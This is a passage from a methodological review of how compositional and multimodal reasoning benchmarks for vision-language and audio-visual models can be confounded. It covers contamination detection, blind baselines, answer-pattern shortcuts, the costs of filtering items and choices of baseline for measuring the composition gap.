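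The last row raises the share of correct concepts to the power k + 1. The results are close to the real scores, so most of the steep decline is expected when more concepts must be correct at once. The share of correct concepts also falls, from 91% to 79%, but the mix of concepts changes too. Under the sampling rule, objects make up about 63% of the concepts at k = 1 and 34% at k = 7, and objects are among the easier concepts for Qwen-Image.

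It is hard to use k as a measure of novelty because raising k also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. At k = 1 there are fewer than 5,000 combinations, and many of them, like a red car, are common on the web. At k = 7 almost every combination is probably new, but the model can get any of eight things wrong, so a low score could come from novelty, ordinary errors or both.

Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute the steep drop in accuracy as prompts combine more concepts to the generators' training data. They sampled 1,000 captions from LAION-5B, a public dataset that many generators train on, and found an average of 2.75 concept categories per caption and never more than six. Only 20 captions contained a spatial relation and 24 a shape, compared with 476 that contained a colour. Generators also did poorly on spatial relations and shapes, which fits this explanation. But captions leave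 out much of what the images show. Accuracy would also drop steeply with perfectly varied training data if errors on each concept were independent, because the probabilities of getting each concept right multiply.

Using GPT-4o introduces two further problems. It rejects prompts it classifies as nonsensical, such as one for a triangular person, so the strangest combinations are the most likely to be excluded. It also makes grading mistakes. Its grades matched the majority of human graders 81% of the time, about as often as the humans matched each other (85%). If GPT-4o wrongly rejected 5% of correct concepts, a perfect generator would score only 66% at k = 7, because even rare mistakes add up over many concepts.

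Evaluations also have to report the number of attempts. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) used Qwen-Image to generate 16 pictures for each prompt and a second model to select the best. This gave 50% at k = 7, compared with 17% in the table. Correcting pictures step by step, with the same total number of generated or edited images, raised it to 67%. If the 16 attempts had been independent, each with a 17% chance of being right, at least one should have been right about 95% of the time. So either the failures were concentrated on certain prompts or the second model often passed over a correct picture.

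### New pictures from a program

A program can also generate new images, which cannot have been in the training data of an older model. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) does this for binding and spatial relations. Its program fills in templates from a list of 250 objects, 20 colours and four relations, producing captions such as "a monitor to the left of a bicycle on a white background". A language model, Gemma 3, writes a second version of each caption that places the same objects in a realistic scene. Stable Diffusion 3.5 makes an image for each caption, and other models check the objects, their number and their properties. About 175,000 images passed these checks.

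The model must choose the right caption for each image. In the "swap" test, the wrong captions have the same objects and colours in different pairings. With two objects, the best of 20 CLIP-style models got about 76% right, where guessing gives 50%. With three objects, the best model got 20%, barely above the 17% from guessing. Models that answer in words did much better, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 90% with either two or three objects on a white background.

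A harder "confusion" test adds captions that repeat an object or a colour, like "a red cube and a red sphere". Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 66% with two objects to 32% with three. Sbrolli and colleagues see this as a failure of binding, but the third object also raised the number of captions to choose from, from 16 to 729. People scored about 96%, but they had at most 50 options.

The images are new, but they may show familiar combinations. There are almost 12 million ways to choose two objects and give them different colours, but all of these scenes are built from only 5,000 pairings of one object with one colour, and some of those, such as a red chair, are common. Only 26% of the two-object colour scenes on white backgrounds passed the checks, and only 3% of those with three objects. The scenes that passed are probably more familiar than those that failed, because generators tend to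 do best on what appeared often in their training data. Stable Diffusion had more trouble with magenta and olive than with other colours, and with "under" than with "over". Gemma 3 also had an advantage in the test because it had helped check the colours, so images whose colours it misread had already been rejected.

The template can also be familiar. Anyone can use the published program to generate any number of practice items, and for a model trained on them, the next batch would be new only in its details. Some evidence suggests that this kind of practice transfers poorly. TripletCLIP, which was trained on wrong captions designed to be hard, beat an ordinary CLIP model by 9 points on two-object colour swaps but by only 3 points on the confusion test.

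Other benchmarks change existing items or keep adding new ones. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) changes the task so that a model cannot rely on having memorised one format. *MMBench-Live* (2026) is continuously updated. Both address possible overlap between benchmarks and training data. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared benchmarks with training sets of up to 100 million items and found close matches for as many as 84% of a benchmark's images. The highest figure for images together with their questions and answers was 33%. A match meant a CLIP similarity above 0.9, so some matches could have been different photographs of similar scenes.

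A model cannot recall a photograph taken after its training ended, but a test of composition needs unusual combinations as well as new images.

### Has the model memorised the test?

Contamination detectors alter a test item in a way that should not affect a model that can really answer it. If the score falls, the model may have memorised the original. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) used two such changes. They shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer moved. They also hid important words in captions and asked the model to fill them in, then repeated this with captions machine-translated into Chinese and back.

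They calibrated the method by training versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. This raised accuracy by 9.0 points on the original questions and by 5.9 points on the same questions with their answer options shuffled. The difference shows that the detector worked, but about two thirds of the gain remained after shuffling, so scores on shuffled options were still inflated.

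They then tested 12 models. The table counts the models whose scores fell far enough to meet Song and colleagues' lowest threshold for leakage, which is 0.2 points for options and 1.1 for captions:

| Test items | Change | Models flagged, of 12 | Largest fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, training questions | Options | 5 | 5.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| ScienceQA, test questions | Options | 5 | 2.4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
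| MMStar | Options | 3 | 1.2 (fuyu-8b) |
| COCO | Captions | 7 | 3.7 (GPT-4o) |
| NoCaps | Captions | 7 | 5.1 (idefics2-8b) |
| Vintage | Captions | 4 | 5.7 (Phi-3-vision) |

These rates probably overstate what the method found. A fall of 0.2 points on 2,000 questions is only four questions, so the method would flag many uncontaminated models by chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall of 5.3 points is too large for chance, but a preference for certain answer positions could have caused it. Such a preference may be able to move scores this much, since Yi-VL-6B's score on MMStar rose by 5.2 points after shuffling, which contamination cannot explain. The 5.3-point fall was also on ScienceQA's training questions, which developers are free to use. The method can miss contamination too, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that generalises well from leaked questions will also answer the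 changed versions correctly.

A year later, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the detectors in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*. They deliberately contaminated LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B by training them on MMStar and another benchmark for one to three rounds, with different training methods. On MMStar, a method that rotates the answer options missed two of the six contaminated versions of LLaVA and at least one of Qwen2-VL. Another method, which replaces the wrong options with irrelevant ones and so should make the questions easier, missed all six versions of LLaVA.

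One method changes the image so that a different option becomes correct. For example, a speed-limit sign that read 35 now reads 45, so a model that has memorised "35" will get the new version wrong. Human reviewers removed the altered images that did not give a clear answer, which left about a third of the questions in the MMStar benchmark.

| Model | Training on MMStar | Original images | Altered images |
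|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Three rounds | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Three rounds | 99.0% | 56.0% |

The clean models did better on the altered images, which often show the important detail more clearly, but all 12 contaminated versions did worse. Park and colleagues also found large drops in performance with pairs of real photographs, so flaws in the generated images do not explain the result.

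Contamination in practice may be much fainter. When they trained LLaVA for one round on one of the benchmarks mixed with 665,000 other examples, it scored 51.8% on the original images and 50.0% on the altered ones. Their rule counts this as a detection, but the difference is eight questions out of 440. The leak had not raised the score on the original images, so there was little effect to detect.

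In tests of composition, a model that never saw the test items may also score lower on the altered images. If the change turns a yellow banana purple, for example, the model may fail because it relies on familiar combinations. The method needs altered images that are at least as easy as the originals, but a test of unusual combinations is meant to be harder. The method can help show that a benchmark has leaked, but a lower score on unusual images does not by itself show whether a model memorised test items or relies on familiar combinations.

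Text-only scores can also hint at whether a model was trained on the test questions. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* cites Sphinx-X-MoE, which correctly answered 43.6% of the questions in the MMMU benchmark without seeing the images, while the language model it was built on answered 17.9%. The extra training may have included the questions, or it may have made the model better at guessing.

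### New dates and secret questions

If leaked items raise a model's score, the model should do better on items published before its training data ended than on later ones. This comparison is fair only if the two groups are equally hard. Suppose a model scores 80% on older items and 70% on newer ones, while another model, whose training data ended before either group was published, scores 75% and 70%. The newer items are then about 5 points harder, so exposure accounts for at most 5 points of the first model's 10-point gap.

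A benchmark's date can also be misleading. Song and colleagues conclude that older benchmarks leak more, partly because fewer models seemed contaminated on MMStar than on ScienceQA. But MMStar is a selection of questions from earlier benchmarks, so its questions are older than MMStar itself. And two of the largest drops in their caption tests were on Vintage, which they chose because it was recent.

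Keeping the questions secret avoids these comparisons. Yu and colleagues published only 10 of their skills and 10 of their topics because training on sample answers can raise Skill-Mix scores. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) later explored this effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that independent groups could maintain similar tests for areas such as law or coding and publish about a tenth of the skills and topics.

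Testing a closed model, however, can reveal much of the list to the company that runs it. To test GPT-4, Yu and colleagues had to send OpenAI the prompts, which name the topic and define the skills. With 100 combinations at each of five values of k, those prompts would have contained nearly every topic and skill on the list. Testers can avoid this by running open models on their own computers, but for a closed model they have to trust the company not to train on what they send. Even complete secrecy only rules out training on the test itself, because a model may still have the same combinations in its training data from elsewhere on the web.

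## How can a model score well without combining anything?

A test item can be new, unusual and secret and still not require the combination of skills its designer had in mind. Suppose a question about a street photograph is "What colour is the sidewalk?" The designer may want a model to find the sidewalk and then judge its colour, but a language model can use the word "sidewalk" as a shortcut and answer "grey" without seeing the photograph. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a question like this to show that an item can contain all the visual evidence and still not test whether a model uses it.

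The simplest check is a blind baseline, which is a model's score without the image, audio or video. It can be surprisingly high. MMMU is a benchmark of college-level questions with images. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without the images. They counted refusals as wrong, so GPT-4o could probably have scored higher by guessing instead of refusing.

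A model that could guess the sidewalk's colour without the image may well still use the image when it is given one, so a high blind baseline does not show that models ignore images. A low blind baseline does not rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts rely on the image. In the gSCAN items where colour alone identified the yellow square, a model would fail without the grid, but with the grid it could succeed without combining colour and shape.

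### Captions that sound wrong

Winoground, from 2022, was an early attempt to block shortcuts in image-caption tests. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". *BEiTScore* (2026) describes three ways to score it. The text score measures whether a model picks the right caption for an image, the image score whether it picks the right image for a caption, and the group score whether it gets everything in the item right. If $s_{ij}$ is the model's score for image i with caption j, and the true pairs are 1-1 and 2-2, the group score requires

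$$\min(s_{11}, s_{22}) > \max(s_{12}, s_{21})$$

A blind model cannot pass. It gives a caption the same score with either image, so it ranks the same caption higher for both images and gets one of them wrong. Random scores pass one time in six, because the two true pairs only need to get the two highest of the four scores. A model that relies heavily on how plausible a caption sounds can therefore score below chance. This may be why SigLIP-B16, a CLIP-style model, scored only 10.25% in *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025).

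Zhu and colleagues consider the group score too strict. Their alternative accepts an item if

$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$$

If the first caption sounds more plausible, $s_{11}$ and $s_{21}$ both rise, so the effect cancels out. SigLIP-B16 scored 67% under this rule. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, which was reported as the first result above the human score of 85.5%. But the human score is a group score, where guessing gives 17%, while guessing gives 50% under the new rule. If we assume that a model or person either knows an answer or guesses, both results correspond to knowing about 83% of the answers, so GPT-4.1 was roughly level with people.

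Experts wrote Winoground by hand, which limits its size. ARO, also from 2022, uses wrong captions made by altering correct ones, but the correct and altered captions share a single image, so a model can again pick the right caption without looking at the image. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, gave the captions without the images to GPT-2, a small text model from 2019. Their method uses GPT-2 to score how predictable each caption's words are and picks the caption with the highest average.

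| Part of ARO | Correct caption | A wrong caption | Guessing | CLIP | BLIP | GPT-2, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | the wood floor and the black bag | the black floor and the wood bag | 50% | 61% | 89% | 77% |
| Relation | the plate is on the table | the table is on the plate | 50% | 60% | 53% | 85% |
| Order (COCO) | a fire hydrant on a city street | on a city a fire hydrant street | 20% | 48% | 21% | 95% |
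| Order (Flickr) | group gathered to go snowmobiling | group go snowmobiling gathered | 20% | 59% | 25% | 96% |

The wrong captions in ARO's order tests are ungrammatical, and those in its other two parts are often implausible, such as a caption that puts a table on a plate. GPT-2 beat every image-caption model in the comparison except BLIP on attribution. The problem with the wrong captions is separate from the overlap with COCO that Peng and colleagues found in ARO.

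The shortcut also affected attempts to improve the models. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to reject captions with swapped words. In the replication by Wu, Li and colleagues, it got 74.9% on attribution, compared with 63.2% for CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning. On the items where text models preferred the wrong caption, roughly 15% of the total, NegCLIP got 61.7% and the fine-tuned CLIP got 60.4%. Nearly all of NegCLIP's advantage therefore came from items that a model could get right by choosing the more natural caption. BLIP got 88.1% on the items where text models preferred the wrong caption and 88.6% overall, so it did not depend on the shortcut.

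SugarCrepe (2023) tried to fix this by using a language model to write wrong captions that sounded natural, then filtering the items to balance them, so that text-only models preferred the wrong caption about as often as the right one. This removed the cues that those text models could detect, but a model could still learn other signs of an altered caption.

SugarCrepe++ (2024) therefore added a second correct caption. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) explains that the wrong caption is closer in wording to the first correct caption than the second correct caption is. For a photograph of a cat under a table, the correct captions might be "a cat sleeps under the table" and "beneath the table, a cat is taking a nap", and the wrong one "a cat sleeps on the table". A model has to rank both correct captions above the wrong one, which random guessing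 would achieve a third of the time.

Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, ran both tests on a range of small CLIP-style models. "Replace" items change a word and "swap" items exchange two words:

| | SugarCrepe, replace | SugarCrepe++, replace | SugarCrepe, swap | SugarCrepe++, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.0% | 69.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
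| NegCLIP | 85.0% | 69.1% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5% | 53.7% | 74.6% | 32.2% |
| C²LIP | 88.3% | 79.7% | 73.1% | 55.2% |

DAC-LLM, which trained on altered captions, beats the original CLIP on SugarCrepe but does much worse on SugarCrepe++ and is at chance on swaps. The stricter scoring cannot explain the drop, because CLIP's score on "replace" items fell by only about 10 points, while DAC-LLM's fell by 36. DAC-LLM probably learned to recognise typical alterations and to rely on wording more than meaning. C²LIP, the new model from Pham and colleagues, trained on short phrases such as "a red couch" without any wrong captions, and it did best on both kinds of SugarCrepe++ item in the table.

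We can infer little about the largest current models from these 2026 scores. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) found that the models of its time scored well below people, especially on items that swapped objects or attributes or replaced relations. SugarCrepe++ still has only one image per item, so unlike Winoground it cannot guarantee that a model that ignores the image will fail. Such a model can pass if the wrong caption happens to be the least plausible of the three.

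### Patterns in the test's own answers

Some shortcuts are visible only across many items. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, most of them made from templates. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". CV-Bench, an image benchmark, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one.

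An ordinary blind baseline can miss such patterns, because a model that has never seen the test does not know them. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that designers train a blind model on the test itself before they release it. It works like this:

1. Delete the images or videos, but keep the questions, options and correct answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into five groups.
3. Train a text model, here Qwen2-7B from 2024, on four of the groups and score it on the fifth.
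4. Repeat until each group has been the fifth once. Every question then has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Subtract the score that the same model had before this training.

The result estimates how much a model can learn from patterns in the test itself, separately from what it already knew. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Numerical answers earn partial credit for being close.

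| Benchmark | Blind score before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench look equally safe before training, with blind scores of 24.2% and 25.5%. After training, scores rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions. MMMU has the opposite problem. Training on its text barely improved Qwen2-7B's score, so GPT-4o's 52.3% probably came from general knowledge. The CV-Bench gain is less certain than the others because it ranged from 13 to 18 points across repeated runs. The gains come from unrounded scores.

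This check is relevant even though models do not normally train on the test's answers, because developers can generate practice questions from the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Much of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning could therefore have come from learning which answers are common.

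To reduce the problem, they wrote filters for each type of question and removed 54% of VSI-Bench. One cue was how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, because a model can estimate the size of a dishwasher without seeing it. The trained LLaVA-Video-7B then scored as follows:

| | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| After filtering | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 |

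Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 points on average, so the choice of questions mattered. An automatic method that repeatedly removed the most predictable questions and rechecked the rest raised the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

The filtered test still has shortcuts. After practising on VSI-style questions, the model scores 32.0% blind, well above the 20.3% it got before. Brown and colleagues warn that removing questions can create new patterns, and they did not repeat the five-group procedure on the remaining 2,362 questions.

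### When one image is enough

Tests with several images have a shortcut that a blind baseline cannot detect. Suppose a model has to decide whether the statement "both pictures show a dog" is true. If the first picture has no dog, the model can answer "false" without looking at the second.

In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched 32,688 items from 19 public benchmarks for ones that models could answer without combining images. They first removed 545 items that four open models all answered correctly from a single image, regardless of the order of the options. Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, then tried each remaining item with no images and with all of them, and named one image that was enough to answer it, if there was one. A person settled disagreements between the two models. In total, one image was enough for 21.2% of the items, and the question alone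 was enough for another 3.0%. In MaRVL, where a model judges statements about pairs of photographs, these two groups made up 55.8% of the items.

These percentages depend partly on judgement. Human reviewers agreed with the verdicts in 82.6% of their answers on a sample of 1,000 items, about as often as they agreed with each other. But Cho and colleagues also tested the verdicts on 23 open models by turning some of the images grey. They calculated how much of the benefit of seeing all the images a model gets from just one:

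$$\rho = \frac{\text{accuracy with one image} - \text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with all images} - \text{accuracy with none}}$$

A model that scores 30% with no images, 54% with one and 60% with all of them has a ρ of 0.8. The median ρ was 0.78 on items the check removed and 0.18 on items it kept, which is good evidence that the check's decisions were mostly right.

Models also seem to rely on one image when a question requires several. On the items that passed the check, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers from three open models matched an answer the same model gave when given only one image. A random wrong option would have matched about half the time. Some of these matches may have another cause, since a model that misreads one image could make the same mistake with or without the others.

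Cho and colleagues built a benchmark from items that need more than one image. It has about 18,700 items, including 1,406 that they rewrote. On a subset of 400 hard items that they checked by hand, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra 62.8%.

### When sound or vision is enough

Audio-visual benchmarks have a similar problem. *OmniReasoning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-Plus on four of them without the audio. The model scored 57.9% on WorldSense, 68.8% on Daily-Omni, 44.9% on OmniVideoBench and 60.4% on JointAVBench.

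*EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for WorldSense, with 14.4% of questions answerable from the text alone, 14.2% from the audio alone and 15.7% from the video alone. These shares are below the 25% that guessing gives on four-option questions, so they must come from a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy. The 57.9% includes lucky guesses. With four options per question, it would correspond to knowing about 44% of the answers and guessing the rest. Hu and colleagues caution that their shares also depend on the models they used.

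Lin and colleagues built OmniReasoningBench, a test whose questions are meant to require both audio and video. In one example, a model has to find the difference between a mother's birth year and the year engraved inside a ring. It must work out the birth year from her age, given in the audio, and the date on a calendar, shown in the video, then compare it with the engraving. They kept a candidate question only if a model answered it correctly with both audio and video but failed with the question alone, the audio alone and the video alone.

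The benchmark's evaluation also included a stronger control than a blind baseline. Each model answered once with only the audio and once with only the video, and a question counted as solved if either answer was right. Three models still scored 9.9 to 26.7 points higher when they had both. Answering some questions from audio alone and others from video alone cannot explain this advantage, although the filter may have enlarged it by removing questions that one source could answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score on the benchmark, 57.6%.

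### Does resolving a conflict count as composition?

*C3PO* contains two kinds of item that involve several modalities but require very different things of a model. In the composition items, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) spread the evidence across modalities. For example, a silent video shows someone washing vegetables and then chopping them, while a separate recording begins "First, chop the vegetables". The model is asked which step is missing from the instructions. It needs both sources to answer "washing", because only the video shows the full list of steps and only the audio gives the incomplete instructions.

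In the conflict items, one modality contradicts another. In one item, a video shows a man losing his grip on a heavy television, while a voice falsely says he tripped over a toolbox. The model has to identify the real cause of the drop. In a similar item, someone riding a board down a sandy slope falls when its nose digs into the sand, but the voice says the front of the board snapped off. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated this false claim.

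People got 88.64% right, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 73.17%. The comparison is rough. Only 250 of the 3,404 items had human answers, each from one person, so the human score has a margin of error of about 4 points. Those items were also chosen to cover difficulty levels evenly, while the full benchmark has a different mix. Gemini may also have had an advantage, because an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions and described the media to be made for them.

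Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on conflict items as on composition items overall, scoring 73.4% and 72.8% when its results are weighted by the number of items. Qwen3-Omni, the best open model in the comparison, did worse on conflict items at the simplest of the benchmark's four levels, scoring 42.0% compared with 62.6% on composition.

Many conflict items seem to measure trust in a source more than composition. The video alone shows why the television fell, so a model would probably do better if it could not hear the audio. That makes this a single-modality item by the standard of Lin and colleagues. The model needs to recognise that footage of an event is better evidence than a mistaken description of it. A model could have this useful ability and still fail to combine two partial clues.

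Other conflict items do require some composition. In one type, a speaker says that a ruler in view is only illustrative, and an extra image helps settle the conflict. The model has to connect the spoken warning with the right object and then use the remaining evidence. Ten open models averaged 61.6% on this type and 5.5% on items with a confidently wrong explanation, like the one about the toolbox. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the spoken warning and the extra image. The items with a wrong explanation had neither, so the comparison does not show which of them helped.

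Withholding one modality at a time would help separate the two abilities. Removing the audio should lower the score when the audio contains half of the answer, and raise it when the audio is misleading. A benchmark could then report the two groups of questions separately instead of adding them up as evidence of "cross-modal reasoning".

Current systems can probably score higher than 73.17%. On OmniReasoningBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 52.5%, and the newer and smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash got 57.6%.

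### What filtering costs

The obvious response to shortcuts is to remove every item that a model can answer without all of its inputs. MMStar and MMMU-Pro, a revised version of MMMU, both excluded questions that text-only models got right. But a correct blind answer may just be a lucky guess. Consider the rule that Lin and colleagues used, under which a question has to survive three attempts with missing inputs. If a four-option question really needs everything, each attempt still has a 25% chance of success. With independent guesses, the question survives all three with probability

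$$0.75^3 \approx 0.42$$

so the filter would remove 58% of perfectly valid questions. If the model makes the same guess each time, the loss is 25%. Open-ended questions suffer much less because lucky guesses are rarer.

A filter that requires several models to agree avoids most of these losses but misses more shortcuts. The first stage of ASTERISM removed an item only if four models got it right from one image in every order of the options, which almost never happens by luck. This removed 1.7% of the items, while in the full check, one image or the question alone was enough to answer 24.2%.

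Filtering can also favour one model over another. Suppose models A and B can both use the image to answer the same 400 of 1,000 four-option questions, and guess on the other 600. Each should score about 55%. The designer then removes the 250 questions that A gets right without the image, which should include about 100 of the 400 and 150 of the 600. If A makes the same guesses with the image as without it, the filter has removed all of its lucky guesses, and its score falls to 300 out of 750, or 40%. B made different guesses, so it still scores about 55%, 15 points above A, even though the two models are equally good.

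Requiring the model to succeed when it has all the inputs causes a different bias, because it removes questions that are too hard for that model but not for others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which numbered points on a graph show a nerve cell's resting potential. A model needs both the question and the graph to answer, but if the models used for checking are poor at reading graphs, seeing the graph will not help them, and the item will wrongly look flawed. The 400 hard ASTERISM items have a related bias, since Cho and colleagues chose those that were hardest for open models. Comparisons with commercial models may therefore be somewhat unfair to the open ones.

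Filtering can also leave a different mix of items from the one the designer wanted. If a filter removes every grey sidewalk, the remaining sidewalks have unusual colours. A lower score could then mean that the model had been guessing, or that it has trouble with rare combinations of object and colour. Filtering would also unbalance the statements about pairs of pictures. A model can sometimes reject "Both pictures show a dog" after seeing one picture, but it always needs both to confirm the statement, so removing the items that need only one picture would leave mostly true statements. In VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues' filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2.3% of the easy ones. They therefore released the filtered version as a separate test and do not recommend it as a replacement for the original.

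An item can be rewritten without changing its images. Cho and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 write new questions in which every option pairs evidence from different images. Human reviewers answered 94% of the rewritten items correctly and judged that 98% needed more than one image. Cho and colleagues also kept questions where the task is to find the right page in a long document, even though one page contains the answer. A simple single-image filter would have removed these questions, but choosing the page is part of the skill being tested.

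Another option is to ask for the evidence along with the answer. In the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, a model also has to give the times at which the relevant sounds and images occur. Their stricter score is zero for a wrong answer. For a right one, it is

$$\min(\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{audio}}, \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{visual}})$$

where IoU is the time shared by the model's intervals and the experts' intervals, divided by the total time that either covers. A model that finds only the sound gets no credit. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 79.4% of the questions correctly but scored 35.1% on this measure, compared with 94.3% for human experts. The difference does not mean that it guessed more than half of its correct answers, because a model can use the right moment in a video and still report its start and end badly. On a more lenient measure, which gives credit for any overlap with the experts' intervals,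 it scored 70.8%. But a model could do well on that one by naming the whole video.

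## Did the combination fail, or one of the skills?

A model can get a photographed sum wrong because it misreads the numbers, because it makes an arithmetic error, or because it fails to combine the two skills even though each works well alone. Testing each skill separately can distinguish these cases. Balter and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models multiplication problems as text, images and speech, and separately tested whether they could identify the numbers. The models did so more than 99% of the time in every format, even where their multiplication accuracy dropped substantially, so misreading can explain very little of the drop.

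Skills are rarely that close to perfect. The tester then has to work out what score to expect from a model that combines its skills without loss. The shortfall from this expected score is the composition gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{baseline} - \text{direct accuracy}$$

Direct accuracy is the model's score when it gets the whole task at once. Researchers can choose the baseline in several ways, and their choice can determine whether there seems to be a gap.

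### Four baselines

Suppose a task needs one skill and then another, such as finding the cups in a photograph and then counting them.

| Baseline | How to get it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Multiply the accuracies on separate tests of the two skills | Errors are independent, the separate tests are as hard as the same steps within the task, and a wrong first step always leads to a wrong answer |
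| Components correct | Keep only items where the model got every component right, and expect 100% | The right answers were not lucky, and the components include everything the task needs |
| Cascaded inference | Call the same model twice, once to write down the result of the first step and once to work from that text | The chosen steps suit the model, and the written result contains all that the second step needs |
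| Oracle inference | Give the model the correct result of the first step | The first skill is perfect, since any error in it counts towards the gap |

The product baseline can do without the assumption of independence. If the accuracies on the two skills are a and b, the share of items on which the model has both skills right must lie in the range

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \ \le\ P(\text{both right}) \ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

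For example, if a model's accuracies on two skills are 90% and 80%, their product is 72%, and the expected accuracy on the combined task ranges from 70% to 80% depending on how the errors overlap. A direct score of 60% would indicate a gap regardless of the overlap, but a score of 71% would be hard to interpret because it is below the product and still within the range.

### Reading, counting and playing cards

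Ontalvilla and colleagues define the gap as cascaded minus direct accuracy, and give oracle scores where they can. They tested seven open models on three tasks. The first used questions from five text benchmarks on mathematics, science and general knowledge, which they turned into images. The second was counting objects in photographs from two datasets. The third used pictures of four playing cards. The model had to identify where a new card belonged in a sorted row, or add up the cards under special rules, such as counting red cards double.

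Each entry gives the average direct score, then the average cascaded score:

| Model | Text in images | Counting | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B | 18.9%, 41.1% | | 12.0%, 12.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6-Mistral-7B | 29.1%, 45.7% | | 17.6%, 21.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4%, 74.5% | | 28.0%, 50.9% |
| Molmo-7B | 53.1%, 61.8% | 58.6%, 24.6% | 38.8%, 46.8% |
| Molmo-72B | 75.4%, 80.9% | 61.0%, 59.5% | 79.4%, 85.3% |
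| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.7%, 80.1% | 65.9%, 70.5% | 54.7%, 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.5%, 89.8% | 67.2%, 70.6% | 97.7%, 98.4% |

The blanks are for models not trained to detect objects. Every model has a gap on text in images, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B's is only 0.4 points, which Ontalvilla and colleagues don't consider meaningful. The Qwen models were trained on invoices, forms and receipts, so their training probably covered working from text in an image. It was less likely to have covered the card games, and the smaller Qwen model's gap was larger on those.

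For the Molmo models, the cascade did worse than the direct method on counting. Molmo-7B counted objects in photographs (56.6%) better than it counted correct lists (38.1%), and it detected the objects correctly only 46.8% of the time on the same dataset, COCO-Count. Multiplying the two component scores gives 17.8%, close to the cascaded score of 16.1%. That score is about 40 points below the direct score, so the gap is about minus 40 points. Because Molmo-7B's component skills are weak, the cascaded baseline is too low for a positive gap to show up, and the negative gap is not evidence that the model combines skills unusually well.

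Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a more useful case because it has the skills. On COCO-Count, it detected objects correctly 67.65% of the time and counted the items in correct lists with 99.53% accuracy. Its direct score was 66.36%.

| Baseline | Expected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 67.3% | 1.0 points |
| Cascaded | 70.3% | 4.0 points |
| Oracle | 99.5% | 33.2 points |

Correlated errors make little difference here, because counting is so accurate that the share with both skills right must be between 67.2% and 67.7%. The oracle gap is mostly due to detection errors. The cascade scores higher than both the product and the detection score, probably because a faulty list can still give the right count, as when the model misses one cup and lists another twice.

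So this model has almost no gap by one baseline and a modest gap by another. The cascaded figure seems the better guide, because the model reached that score with its own skills, while the product is only an estimate. The larger Qwen model has a gap of about 5 points by either baseline.

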